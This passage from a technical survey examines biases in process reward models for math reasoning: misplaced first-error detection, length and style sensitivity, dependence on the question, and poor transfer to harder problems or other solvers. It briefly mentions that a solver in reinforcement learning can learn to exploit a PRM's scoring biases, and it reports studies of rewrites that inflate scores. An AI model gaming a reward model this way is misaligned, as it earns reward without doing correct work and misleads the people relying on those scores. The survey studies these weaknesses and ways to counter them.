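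PRMs have improved since then. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from January 2025, scores 73.5, and GenPRM with eight averaged checks scores 80.5. Both are still below o1-mini's 2024 result. Progress among PRMs that don't write checks seems slow. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* compared its method with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. The new method did 4.2% better on MATH, but the older PRM, which was trained on far more step labels, had the best overall result.

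### Why blame lands on the wrong step

When a researcher uses a cut-off to find the first error, a PRM that places it too early has over-criticised a correct step, and one that places it too late has neglected the faulty step. Anything that causes over-criticism or error neglect can therefore also cause localisation bias. PRMs that predict success can misplace the first error for other reasons too.

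A forecast can fall at a correct but unpromising step. Suppose a small model tries to add the whole numbers from 1 to 200 one at a time. Its first line, 1 + 2 = 3, is true, but the model will probably slip in one of the remaining 198 additions. If its chance of success falls from 90% to 20%, an accurate forecast falls to 0.20, and a cut-off of 0.5 places the first error at this correct step. The relative-progress labels behind GenPRM would also mark the step wrong, because the ratio of the two rates is 0.22, below the threshold of 0.8.

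A forecast can also fall too late. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts from a wrong step, in 10% from the next step, and never from the one after that. With eight attempts per step, a hard Monte Carlo label of 0 first appears at these steps with the following probabilities:

| Step | Success rate of one attempt | Chance that the first label of 0 falls here |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong step | 30% | 6% |
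| One step later | 10% | 41% |
| Two steps later | 0% | 54% |

Even a PRM that learned these labels perfectly would place the error one or two steps late in 94% of such cases.

Late blame can also arise in a PRM that judges steps, because some errors become obvious only through their consequences. In the rectangle example, the solver takes the length to be 10 cm. Suppose it then adds that a 7 cm by 10 cm rectangle has a perimeter of 34 cm. This is true, but it conflicts with the perimeter of 24 cm given in the problem. A PRM that missed the error in step 2 may detect the conflict and reject the new line. Because the PRM reads from left to right, it cannot then lower the score of step 2.

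### Late detection

Li and colleagues looked for this delay on *Socratic-PRMBench*, their benchmark of planted errors, by comparing where the real errors were with where models reported errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the general model o3-mini tended to report errors later than they occurred, unlike Math-Shepherd.

The delay may come from ordinary error neglect rather than from difficulty tracing an error to its source. The average solution in the benchmark has three wrong steps, and the Qwen PRM rejects 42.9% of wrong steps. If it judged three wrong steps independently, it would reject the first one 43% of the time, miss it and reject a later one 38%, and miss all three 19%. Nearly half of its detections would therefore be late.

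The benchmark's figures show that the type of error also varies with position. The last column gives the Qwen PRM's average score across the error types in each pattern, using PRMBench's combined score.

| Reasoning pattern | Average position of first error | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B score |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the problem | 1.5 | 60 |
| Splitting it into parts | 3.0 | 57 |
| Gathering relevant facts | 3.1 | 59 |
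| Deducing a conclusion | 5.4 | 71 |
| Checking earlier work | 6.9 | 66 |
| Combining results | 7.2 | 79 |

The PRM does worst on the three patterns whose errors come earliest. It may have trouble with early steps, or with misread problems and incomplete plans, which naturally come at the start. Li and colleagues favour an explanation of the second kind, suspecting that deductions dominate PRM training data, which then contains too few examples of the other patterns. Planting the same type of error early in some solutions and late in others would help separate the two explanations.

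Outside mathematics, too, finding the first error is harder than judging individual steps. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the work of AI agents that use tools. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, judged 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. *AgentProcessBench* suggests that an early mistake can lead to later ones, which hide the original cause.

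Part of that gap arises because errors compound. At an accuracy of 81.6% per step, two independent judgements are both right only 67% of the time. Across models, the two measures correlated closely (0.90), which suggests that better judgement of single steps would also improve localisation, even if it did not close the gap.

### Predicting the position of the first error

A developer can also train a PRM to predict where a solution first goes wrong. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, call their version conditional reward modelling (CRM). For each step t, the model predicts h(t), the probability that the solution goes wrong at that step if all earlier steps were sound. Two other quantities follow from it:

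chance of no error up to step t: S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

chance that the first error is at step t: p(t) = h(t) × S(t − 1), with S(0) = 1

The rectangle solution shows how they fit together. Its scores of 0.96, 0.12 and 0.09 can serve as values of S.

| Step | h: goes wrong here if sound so far | S: no error so far | p: first error is here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
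| 2 | 0.875 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The remaining 0.09 is the probability that no step is wrong. In CRM, the probabilities of every possible position of the first error and of no error therefore add up to 1. Since S is a product of numbers no greater than 1, it can never rise from one step to the next, so a CRM could not produce the triangle solution's sequence of 0.20, 0.66 and 0.92 as values of S.

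For a solution with the right answer, which has T steps, training minimises −log S(T). For a solution with a wrong answer and a first error at step z, it minimises the sum of two terms:

−log(1 − S(T)) − log p(z)

The first term rewards the model for predicting failure, and the second rewards it for placing the failure at the right step. Suppose another model gives the rectangle steps h values of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.90. It assigns about the same probability to the solution failing, so its first term is still about 0.09. But it puts most of that probability on step 3 and only 0.096 on a first error at step 2, so the second term rises from 0.17 to 2.34.

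Zhang, Shan and colleagues contrast this with PRMs that treat steps in isolation. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because an ordinary PRM already reads the earlier steps before it scores a new one. The term −log p(z) is also identical to the usual cross-entropy loss on the steps up to and including the first error:

−log p(z) = −log h(z) − log(1 − h(1)) − … − log(1 − h(z − 1))

A developer who deletes every step after the first error, as the Qwen team did, is therefore already training with most of the CRM loss. In training, CRM adds only the term for overall failure. A model can reduce this term by raising h at any step, including a correct one, so the term does not help with localisation by itself.

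Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained CRM and several other reward models on Math-Shepherd's data and compared how well they chose the best of 128 solutions. GSM-Plus contains varied grade-school problems, and MATH500 contains 500 problems from MATH.

| Base model of the PRM | Problem set | Standard PRM (%) | CRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GSM-Plus | 66.7 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | MATH500 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
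| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM-Plus | 68.9 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 47.6 | 50.6 |

CRM scored two or three points higher in three of the four comparisons. A perfect selector would have reached 90.2% on MATH500, so most of the possible improvement remains. With only eight solutions to choose from, the standard PRM on the Qwen base model scored higher than CRM on MATH500, at 54.2% against 53.0%.

CRM's scores were also easier to compare across problems. When the researchers pooled solutions to different problems and ranked them by score, solutions with right answers came nearer the top with CRM than with the other reward models. This helps developers who want to use one cut-off score for all problems.

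None of these results measures localisation directly, because they depend only on whether the final answers are right. CRM also learns error positions from its training data, and Math-Shepherd's positions come from Monte Carlo labels. If those labels put the error two steps late, CRM will learn to do the same.

### Using later steps as evidence

If an error only becomes obvious later, a checker can read the later steps before deciding which step was wrong. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this by prompting a language model, without any training. The method is called Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO).

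PRO uses the model to check each block of a solution in two ways. The usual forward check tests whether the block follows from the problem and the accepted blocks before it. The second check tests whether the block is a valid basis for the next one. PRO rejects any block that fails the forward check. If a block passes the forward check but fails the second, PRO splits it and the next block into smaller steps and checks them again. This removes some conflicts, which arose only because one block contained too much.

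The earliest remaining conflict shows where the error becomes visible, which may not be where it began. The model therefore reads the whole solution and lists the most likely sources of the error. PRO adds the position of the visible conflict to this list, then uses rewritten versions of the candidate steps as evidence to choose among the candidates.

The triangle solution shows why the distinction is useful. A forward checker that is weak at geometry might accept the claim that D is the excentre. In step 2, the solver writes BD/DC = 1/2 after stating in step 1 that the two lengths are equal. The checker could spot this contradiction without the definition of an excentre. Tracing it back would lead to the assumption that AD bisects the angle at A, and then to the claim about the excentre.

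Wang and colleagues prove that, if all checks are perfect, adding the second question never delays the first alarm and sometimes brings it forward. That it never causes a delay is true almost by definition, since the procedure takes the earliest alarm from a larger set. They also prove that no rule based only on the forward check can always find this earlier alarm. Neither result guarantees that the earlier alarm is at the real error.

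The second question can flag a step too early. Suppose step 3 is correct, but the solver draws an invalid conclusion from it in step 4. The second question then flags step 3, because step 3 is not a valid basis for step 4. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a failed link does not show which of the two blocks is at fault, and they leave the later stages to determine that. The procedure therefore depends on how well the language model can compare possible sources of the error.

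The second question can also cause false alarms when neighbouring steps are independent. In the earlier example, the solver correctly finds x from one equation and y from another, but the second result does not depend on the first. Even if only 5% of links raised such a false alarm, 30% of flawless eight-step solutions, which have seven links each, would contain at least one unless the closer check removed it.

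Wang and colleagues report that PRO improved on strong verification methods in several kinds of reasoning, including medical questions. But reading ahead has two drawbacks that a forward check avoids. Sun and colleagues found that reasoning models are more likely to accept a flawed argument if it ends in the right answer, and a checker given the whole solution is also given that answer. Reading ahead also requires the next step to exist, so beam search cannot use it to judge the newest step.

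A developer can avoid that wait by using later steps only when labelling training data. Xie and colleagues do this in their label correction, which discounts continuations that repair the step being labelled. They instruct the judge model to ignore repairs of unrelated mistakes, so that a correct step is not blamed for a later mistake. The PRM trained on these labels still reads left to right and can score a step as soon as the solver has written it.

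## Scoring bias: one coin problem, two correct endings, scores of 0.68 and 0.12

Liu and colleagues illustrate scoring bias with a coin puzzle. Someone has seven bags with the same number of coins in each, finds an eighth bag containing 53 coins, and redistributes all the coins equally among the eight bags. The total is now more than 200. What is the smallest number of coins the person could have had before finding the extra bag?

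If each bag held n coins, 7n + 53 must be divisible by 8, so n = 8k + 5 for some whole number k, and the new total is 56k + 88. The total first exceeds 200 when k = 3, at 256 coins, so the person started with 256 − 53 = 203 coins.

Both printed solutions use this method and reach 203, one in six steps and the other in four. They differ most in how they divide the work after n = 8k + 5 into steps.

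| Work | Score in the six-step solution | Score in the four-step solution |
|---|---|---|
| Finds k = 3 and a total of 256 | 0.79 | 0.12, for all three parts in one step |
| Calculates 7 × 29 = 203 | 0.51 | |
| States the answer | 0.68 | |

The last step has 31 tokens in the six-step solution and 283 in the four-step one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the PRM's training made it sensitive to step length. The score of 0.12 is wrong, because the step is correct and ends with the right answer.

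However, the pair cannot show that length caused the low score, because the longer step also contains more of the solution. If the three scores in the six-step solution were independent probabilities, the chance that all three parts are correct would be 0.79 × 0.51 × 0.68, or about 0.27. Combining the parts into one step could therefore explain some of the drop to 0.12, but not all of it.

The earlier steps also differ, and they are part of the PRM's input when it scores the last one. The four-step solution states its goal as finding the smallest value of 7n + 53, although the problem is to find the smallest 7n. The same n gives both, so this doesn't change the answer, but it could still affect the score.

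The other scores in the six-step solution don't suggest that the model simply gives longer steps lower scores either. The step that derives n = 8k + 5 is several times as long as the last step and scores 0.92, while the short calculation of 7 × 29 scores only 0.51. A better test would divide the last step of the four-step solution into three without changing any words. If the scores rose, the cause would be the amount of text or work in one step, not the wording or method.

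### Two PRMs trained on steps of different lengths

Liu and colleagues also compare two PRMs from the developer RLHFlow. Both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but they learned from solutions by different solvers.

| Average length in the training data | RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per step | 46.6 | 58.4 |
| Tokens per solution | 236.9 | 333.1 |

With the same solver and search budget, searches guided by the Deepseek version used nearly twice as many tokens. This would be expected if PRMs favour steps similar in length to those in their training data. Liu and colleagues also print a beam search in which the Mistral version favoured a short, incorrect solution.

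This is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled test. The two solvers may also have differed in accuracy, wording and the kinds of mistakes they made, so the PRMs could have learned different preferences for reasons other than length. A PRM that rightly favoured careful solutions would also make searches longer. The sizes of the differences also don't match, since the Deepseek version's training steps were only 25% longer and its training solutions 41% longer, although a search could magnify a mild preference by applying it at every step. A controlled test would have to train two PRMs on the same solutions, with the steps reworded to be longer for one of them.

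Searches with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B likewise used more tokens than searches with Skywork-PRM-7B, but their accuracy was nearly the same.

### Lengthening steps without changing the mathematics

*CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, July 2025) tested length more directly. It lengthened the steps in existing solutions to grade-school and competition problems, either by repeating a step's text word for word or by having the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite it in more words. The prompt required DeepSeek to keep the number of steps the same and leave any mistakes uncorrected. In a manual check of 300 rewritten pairs, 95.3% kept the original meaning.

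One example converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. The original step calculates the distance from the origin as √(0² + 3²) = 3. The repeated version contains this calculation twice, and the rewritten version explains it in a longer sentence.

The same PRM consistently gave the longer steps higher scores. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues show this in a plot but report no average difference, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with effects in other tests. This bias is undesirable because the added words contribute nothing to the argument. PRMBench would count the repeated text as an error.

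### How CoLD corrects the scores

CoLD, short for "counterfactually-guided length debiasing", tries to estimate how much of a score comes from length alone and subtract it. The corrected score of a step is

r × s − c × s − α × ℓ

Here r is the PRM's score, ℓ is the length of the step in tokens, and s is a number between 0 and 1 from a separate bias estimator. The constants c and α set the strength of the correction.

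The last term is the **length penalty**. The best overall setting was α = 0.0001, which adds a penalty of 0.01 for every 100 extra tokens. A penalty of 0.1 per token outweighed the other terms and cut average accuracy with one solver from 61.5% to 53.7%.

The **bias estimator** is a small language model meant to detect wordiness that a token count misses, such as redundant phrasing. It reads a garbled copy of each step, in which random noise replaces tokens with others up to five places away in the vocabulary list. The noise preserves the step's length but removes much of its meaning, so the estimator is less able to learn whether the step is correct. Without the noise, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 49.2% to 47.2%.

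**Joint training** adjusts the PRM and the estimator together to minimise

cross-entropy + 0.1 × ρ_r² − 0.5 × ρ_b²

The cross-entropy term trains the PRM and the estimator so that r × s predicts whether a step is correct. Training also pushes the correlation between the PRM's scores and step length (ρ_r) towards zero, and increases the correlation between the estimator's output and step length (ρ_b).

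In an invented example, a 30-token step gets r = 0.80 and s = 0.50, and a wordy 100-token version gets r = 0.90 and s = 0.70. With c = 1.1 and α = 0.0001, the corrected scores are −0.153 and −0.150, so the wordy version's lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.003. The negative values don't affect best-of-N.

The formula makes less sense with other settings. It is equivalent to (r − c) × s − α × ℓ. With c = 1.1, r − c is always negative, so a higher s always lowers the score. But with c = 0.7, which worked best for one of the three main solvers, a higher s raises the score of any step with r above 0.7. If s is higher for longer steps, the estimator then adds to the length bias in the steps the PRM scores highest.

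It is also debatable whether scores should be uncorrelated with length. A step that does more work has more chances to go wrong, so an accurate PRM might well give long steps lower scores on average. Training that removes this correlation could discard useful information along with the bias.

### What the correction changed

To test CoLD, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues gave the PRM eight solutions to each problem and a lengthened copy of each solution, then had it choose the best of the 16. The table shows the results for solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, averaged over MATH500 and the grade-school set GSM-Plus.

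| Correction | Accuracy (%) | Average length of the chosen solution (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 440 |
| Length penalty only | 58.2 | 398 |
| Bias estimator only | 58.2 | 414 |
| Penalty and estimator | 60.1 | 315 |
| Estimator with joint training | 60.7 | 366 |
| All three parts | 61.5 | 258 |

The full method chose solutions that were 41% shorter and raised accuracy by 3.6 points. Some of the reduction in length comes from the test itself, because half of the candidates were artificially padded. Choosing an original over its padded copy shortens the result without changing the answer, so the gain in accuracy must come from choosing different solutions, for example when a padded wrong solution no longer outranks a concise correct one. The gain might be smaller in ordinary pools, which contain less artificial padding.

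The gain was only 1.1 points with each of two weaker solvers. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues also added the penalty and estimator to existing PRMs without retraining them. With Llama's solutions, this raised the accuracy of Qwen's PRM from 59.5% to 61.7%, but with another solver it lowered a EurusPRM model's accuracy from 54.3% to 53.4%. Four corrections designed for reward models that rate whole chatbot replies were less reliable. With Llama's solutions, one raised accuracy and three lowered it.

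CoLD may also help a PRM find errors. On ProcessBench, a PRM with CoLD had a first-error F1 of 60.9, compared with 56.5 for the Qwen team's PRM trained on the same human labels, and most of the gain came on harder problems. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues don't report a result for their own PRM without CoLD, so other differences in training may have contributed to the gain. In reinforcement learning, where a solver can learn to exploit a PRM's scoring biases, adding CoLD to another PRM improved the solver's accuracy and shortened its answers.

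### Why longer steps can score higher or lower

Longer steps scored higher in CoLD, but the long step in the coin solution scored lower. This may be because CoLD's steps were lengthened without adding claims, while the long coin step contains several extra calculations. A PRM could reasonably give lower scores to steps that make more claims and still overrate padded ones.

The PRM may also give low scores to steps much longer than those in its training data. The coin step is 283 tokens, about five to six times as long as the average step in the RLHFlow training data. A PRM could favour longer steps within the usual range but give lower scores to extremely long ones. Neither study tests this, and Liu and colleagues don't say which PRM scored the coin solutions.

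Different PRMs also react differently to the same change. Shihab and colleagues compared five of them in June 2026. When they inserted redundant restatements into solutions, scores rose by more than 10% on 47.6% of solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, 22.4% with Math-Shepherd and only 1.9% with an RLHFlow PRM. Math-Shepherd's average score still fell slightly. A general claim that PRMs prefer long solutions, or short ones, would therefore be wrong for some of them.

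Length alone doesn't explain these effects. Before any changes, the correlation between Math-Shepherd's scores and the correctness of the final answer was 0.381. Restatements reduced it by 0.128, but neutral filler reduced it by only 0.012.

### Reordered and reworded solutions

In Shihab and colleagues' tests, reordering independent steps affected Math-Shepherd and a Skywork PRM most, raising their scores by more than 10% on about three in ten solutions. Adding confident phrases such as "clearly" had less effect, raising scores by more than 10% on 3% to 14% of solutions, depending on the PRM.

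If every score rose equally, best-of-N would select the same solutions, so Shihab and colleagues also measured how much each change weakened the correlation between scores and correctness. Reordering steps reduced Math-Shepherd's correlation from 0.381 to 0.229.

They explain such losses as random noise. If V is the variance of the original scores, and a rewrite adds changes with variance N that are unrelated to the scores or to correctness, then

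new correlation = old correlation × √(V / (V + N))

To produce the drop from 0.381 to 0.229, N would have to be about 1.8 times V. But the paper's plot of the scores doesn't fit this explanation well. After reordering, the scores of wrong solutions rose while those of correct solutions stayed about the same. The change was therefore related to correctness, and it made wrong solutions harder to tell from correct ones.

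*Reward Under Attack*, from March 2026, found much less sensitivity to style. The researchers had GPT-4o rephrase solutions or make them wordier or more concise, and discarded rewrites that changed the reasoning. On average, solution scores fell by 0.01 with a Qwen PRM and by 0.02 to 0.04 with a Skywork PRM. Longer and shorter versions both scored slightly lower than the originals, so scores did not consistently rise or fall with length.

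The method of combining step scores may explain some of the disagreement. For Qwen's PRM, *Reward Under Attack* used the minimum step score as the solution's score. Adding a high-scoring restatement can raise the average, but it can't raise the minimum unless it also changes the scores of later steps. Raising the score of a step that wasn't the lowest doesn't change the minimum either. A PRM could therefore favour wordy steps, as in CoLD, without giving wordy solutions a higher minimum.

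Small changes in score can change the ranking of candidates with similar scores. If two solutions score 0.93 and 0.91, a fall of 0.03 in the higher score reverses their order, whereas the same fall would not change the order if they scored 0.93 and 0.40.

Altered solutions are hard to detect from their scores. Shihab and colleagues tried flagging scores outside the usual range, but almost all the altered solutions scored within it. Adjusting for length helped detect restatements but not reordering, which leaves the length unchanged. The most balanced method took the lower of the PRM's score and a general language model's score. It ranked an altered solution as more suspicious than an unaltered one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

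### A preference for familiar patterns

PRMs may also favour certain styles of reasoning. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (AAAI 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues trained one PRM on mathematics and another on programming. They used each PRM to choose among the same solver's answers in the subject it was trained on, then measured how similar the answers in the two subjects were.

The measure uses a reference language model. For each text, it estimates how much each weight in the model matters by multiplying the weight by its gradient, which shows how the output would respond to a small change in that weight. Two texts count as similar if they depend on the weights in similar ways.

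| Mathematics answers | Programming answers | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected | Unselected | 26.75 |
| Chosen by the PRM | Unselected | 29.07 |
| Unselected | Chosen by the PRM | 29.42 |
| Chosen by the PRM | Chosen by the PRM | 30.95 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that PRMs give higher scores to answers with similar underlying patterns. In one example, answers where the solver stops to reconsider its work score higher.

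This is weaker evidence of bias than the rewriting experiments, because the chosen answers may differ in quality as well as style. PRMs choose correct answers more often than chance, and correct answers may resemble each other more than wrong ones do. Reconsidering a step can also help find mistakes. A fairer comparison would use only correct answers and check whether the ones the PRM chose were still more alike than a random selection. A researcher could test the preference for reconsidering directly by adding a harmless pause for reflection to a solution and checking whether its score rose.

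### Scoring a solution without the question

A PRM should need the question to judge a mathematical solution. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this by removing the question before the PRM scored the solutions and, in another test, by replacing it with the question from a different problem. The table shows average accuracy over four problem sets when a PRM chose the best of 16 solutions, or of eight for the RLHFlow PRM.

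| PRM | No selection (%) | Correct question (%) | No question (%) | Wrong question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Without the question, each PRM still provided more than three quarters of its usual improvement over a single solution. The scores also changed relatively little. *Reward Under Attack* later found that removing the question lowered scores by an average of 0.07 for a Qwen PRM and 0.20 for a Skywork PRM.

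Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models check whether a solution is consistent and do not really understand the problem. But the PRMs' scores clearly do depend on the question when there is one. With the wrong question, the larger Skywork PRM lost nearly all its benefit and the RLHFlow PRM did worse than no selection. Changing the numbers in the right question altered the small Skywork PRM's scores even more than using a question from another problem, particularly on grade-school problems.

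The PRMs may do well without the question partly because solutions often repeat it. Both coin solutions begin by describing the seven bags and the extra 53 coins, so a reader could reconstruct most of the problem. Removing both the question and these opening lines would show how much the PRMs depend on the repeated information. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues removed the first half of the steps but left the question in place.

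Choosing among several attempts at a problem may also require little knowledge of the question if most wrong attempts contain a visible mistake. But the question is essential when a solver misreads it. Suppose a solver reads the perimeter of the 7 cm wide rectangle as 42 cm instead of 24 cm, and so finds a length of 14 cm and an area of 98 cm². Every calculation is right, so the mistake can be found only by checking the solution against the question.

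## Unfamiliar problems, solvers and styles of reasoning

Developers train a PRM on a limited set of solutions, then use it on other problems and with other solvers. Liu and colleagues report that the four failures occur both on MATH, which the PRMs were trained on, and on AIME 2024, which they were not. If so, unfamiliar problems cannot be the only cause.

The printed examples cannot show whether the failures become more frequent on unfamiliar problems. No failure has examples from both the AIME and MATH. The triangle problem used for localisation bias comes from the AIME, and the square root, sine and coin problems come from MATH. A solution to a familiar problem can also be unfamiliar if the solver writes differently from the solvers whose solutions are in the training data.

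In *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) distinguish unfamiliar questions from unfamiliar steps. They gave three solvers a puzzle about five numbers added in pairs. GPT-4o analysed the sums, a large Qwen model set up equations, and a small Qwen model tried out numbers and got the answer wrong. Unfamiliar steps can come from a different solver or a different style of reasoning, such as one in which the solver corrects itself. The evidence on problems, solvers and styles differs enough that each is discussed separately.

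### Harder problems

ProcessBench shows how well PRMs trained mainly on grade-school and competition problems judge solutions to olympiad problems. The first table gives the percentage of flawless solutions that each model accepted. The last row is a general model, for comparison.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 91.7 | 82.0 | 71.1 | 73.0 |
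| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 99.0 | 72.2 | 43.1 | 45.2 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 98.4 | 80.0 | 51.0 | 51.9 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 82.9 | 69.2 | 31.9 | 41.9 |
| Qwen base model, PRM800K data | 95.3 | 90.1 | 87.3 | 86.3 |
| o1-mini | 97.9 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 91.7 |

The second table gives the percentage of flawed solutions in which the model found the first error.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
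|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 32.4 | 18.0 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 33.8 | 21.7 | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 24.2 | 21.4 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 61.8 | 43.8 | 17.9 | 14.0 |
| Qwen base model, PRM800K data | 53.1 | 48.0 | 35.7 | 29.8 |
| o1-mini | 88.9 | 83.5 | 80.2 | 74.8 |

Over-criticism grows sharply in most of these PRMs as problems get harder. RLHFlow's Mistral version rejected 1% of flawless solutions to the grade-school problems in GSM8K and 57% of those in OlympiadBench. The PRM trained on human labels rejected only 9 percentage points more of the flawless solutions on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, but the share of first errors it found fell by 23 points.

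Longer solutions explain a small part of the over-criticism. Flawless solutions average 5.1 steps in GSM8K and 8.7 in OlympiadBench. If Skywork's PRM had judged each step as well on OlympiadBench as on GSM8K, it would have accepted about 73% of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions. It accepted 31.9%, so length accounts for about 10 of the 51 points by which its acceptance rate fell from GSM8K to OlympiadBench.

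The fall in first errors found reflects both error neglect and false alarms on earlier steps. The two can be roughly separated for Skywork's PRM, whose results on flawless solutions imply that it accepts about 96% of correct steps on GSM8K and 88% on OlympiadBench. If the first error comes at the third step on GSM8K and the fourth on OlympiadBench, as is typical of the benchmark, the PRM would reach it without a false alarm in 93% of cases on GSM8K and 67% on OlympiadBench. Its measured results would then imply that it rejects the faulty step about two thirds of the time on GSM8K but only a quarter of the time on OlympiadBench, so error neglect also increases.

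A badly placed cut-off is not the main problem. Zheng and colleagues had chosen Skywork's cut-off on GSM8K, so they also tested the model with the best cut-off for each problem set. On OlympiadBench, this change raised the share of flawless solutions accepted from 31.9% to 48.1%, but first-error F1 rose only from 22.9 to 27.1.

Difficulty may also matter more than familiarity. PRM800K contains only MATH problems, yet the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on it did better on GSM8K than on MATH by both measures. GSM8K's grade-school problems may be unfamiliar to the PRM but still easy to check. General models also have trouble with hard problems. For example, GPT-4o accepted 91.2% of flawless solutions on GSM8K but 58.4% on OlympiadBench.

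Better training makes the decline less steep. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* reports that the F1 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B on *ProcessBench* falls from 87.3 on GSM8K to 71.1 on Omni-MATH. The F1 of an 8-billion-parameter model trained using only final answers falls from 68.9 to 28.3. The models also differ in size, so their training labels may not explain the whole difference.

### Different solvers

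Liu and colleagues compared PRMs using two solvers of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On 500 MATH problems, searches guided by Qwen's PRMs and the larger Skywork PRM improved with more compute for both solvers. Searches guided by Math-Shepherd and the RLHFlow PRMs did poorly with both solvers, and with Llama they did worse than majority voting. On AIME 2024, larger pools of solutions contained many more correct answers, but using the PRMs raised accuracy only moderately.

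The researchers conclude that PRMs transfer poorly between solvers, especially on hard problems, but their results only partly support this. None of the PRMs had been trained on solutions by Llama 3.1, yet several worked well with it. The small Skywork PRM helped Llama but not Qwen's solver, although some of its training solutions came from Qwen models. A PRM's overall quality therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether its training data covered the solver.

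Monte Carlo labels give a clearer reason to expect errors with an unfamiliar solver, because they depend on the model that finishes the solution. If a strong solver succeeds from a correct step 90% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time, a score of 0.9 is accurate for the strong solver but overestimates the weak one's chance of success.

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much such labels depend on the model. They had a Qwen model and a Llama model, fine-tuned on the same data, continue 1,000 solutions from every step. The resulting hard labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions became longer.

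They then trained two PRMs on the same solutions by the Qwen model, one with Monte Carlo labels from that model and the other with labels from OpenAI's o1, which judged the steps. The table shows how often each PRM picked a correct answer from 64 solutions to a MATH problem.

| Solver | PRM with Monte Carlo labels (%) | PRM with o1's labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, which also wrote the training solutions | 76.0 | 78.6 |
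| Llama | 43.6 | 51.8 |

Across pools of 8, 16, 32 and 64 solutions, o1's labels gave an average advantage of 2.6 points with the Qwen solver and 8.4 points with Llama. One would expect this difference if the Monte Carlo PRM had partly learned which partial solutions Qwen can finish. But the Llama solver was also much weaker, which left more room for a good PRM to help.

### Solutions that correct their own mistakes

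Reasoning models often make a mistake, notice it and try again. Yang and colleagues tested PRMs on two sets of solutions with correct final answers. Every step was correct in one set, while in the other the solver made at least one mistake and corrected it. The table shows how often each PRM judged the solution correct.

| PRM | No mistakes (%) | Corrected mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98 | 88 |
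| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93 | 59 |
| Math-Shepherd | 79 | 27 |

Whether these rejections are faults depends on how a developer combines the step scores. Under the minimum rule, a PRM can correctly give the mistaken step a low score, but that one score is enough to reject the whole solution. Under the last-score rule, a rejection means the PRM still gave a low score after the solver had fixed the mistake and reached the right answer, which is over-criticism.

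The two sets may also differ in problem difficulty and solution length. In the data from Yang and colleagues, solutions to harder problems are longer and contain more phrases such as "rethink". A set of corrected solutions could therefore include more long solutions to hard problems, which PRMs reject more often anyway. A cleaner test would compare the scores of the same solution with and without the mistake and its correction.

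Yang and colleagues blame the usual way of preparing training data, in which developers treat everything after the first error as wrong and leave it out. The PRM is therefore never trained on a solution that recovers from an error. This explanation fits PRMs trained only up to the first error, such as Qwen's. It fits Math-Shepherd less well, because its Monte Carlo labels can mark a step after the first error as correct. Math-Shepherd did worst, perhaps because the fine-tuned Mistral model used to produce its training data rarely corrected its own mistakes.

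### Labels for steps after the first error

Yang and colleagues propose two rules for labelling steps that come after a mistake. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on the mistake is labelled wrong. Under "error cessation", a step that fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach is labelled correct.

| Step | What the solver wrote | Usual label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The two widths take up 14 cm. | Correct | Correct |
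| 2 | That leaves 10 cm, so the length is 10 cm. | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | The area is 70 cm². | Unused | Wrong |
| 4 | Wait, the 10 cm cover two sides, so the length is 5 cm. | Unused | Correct |
| 5 | The area is 35 cm². | Unused | Correct |

These rules conflict with conditional reward modelling, which estimates the chance that no error has occurred so far. That estimate would stay low at steps 4 and 5, but a PRM trained with the new rules can raise its score at step 4.

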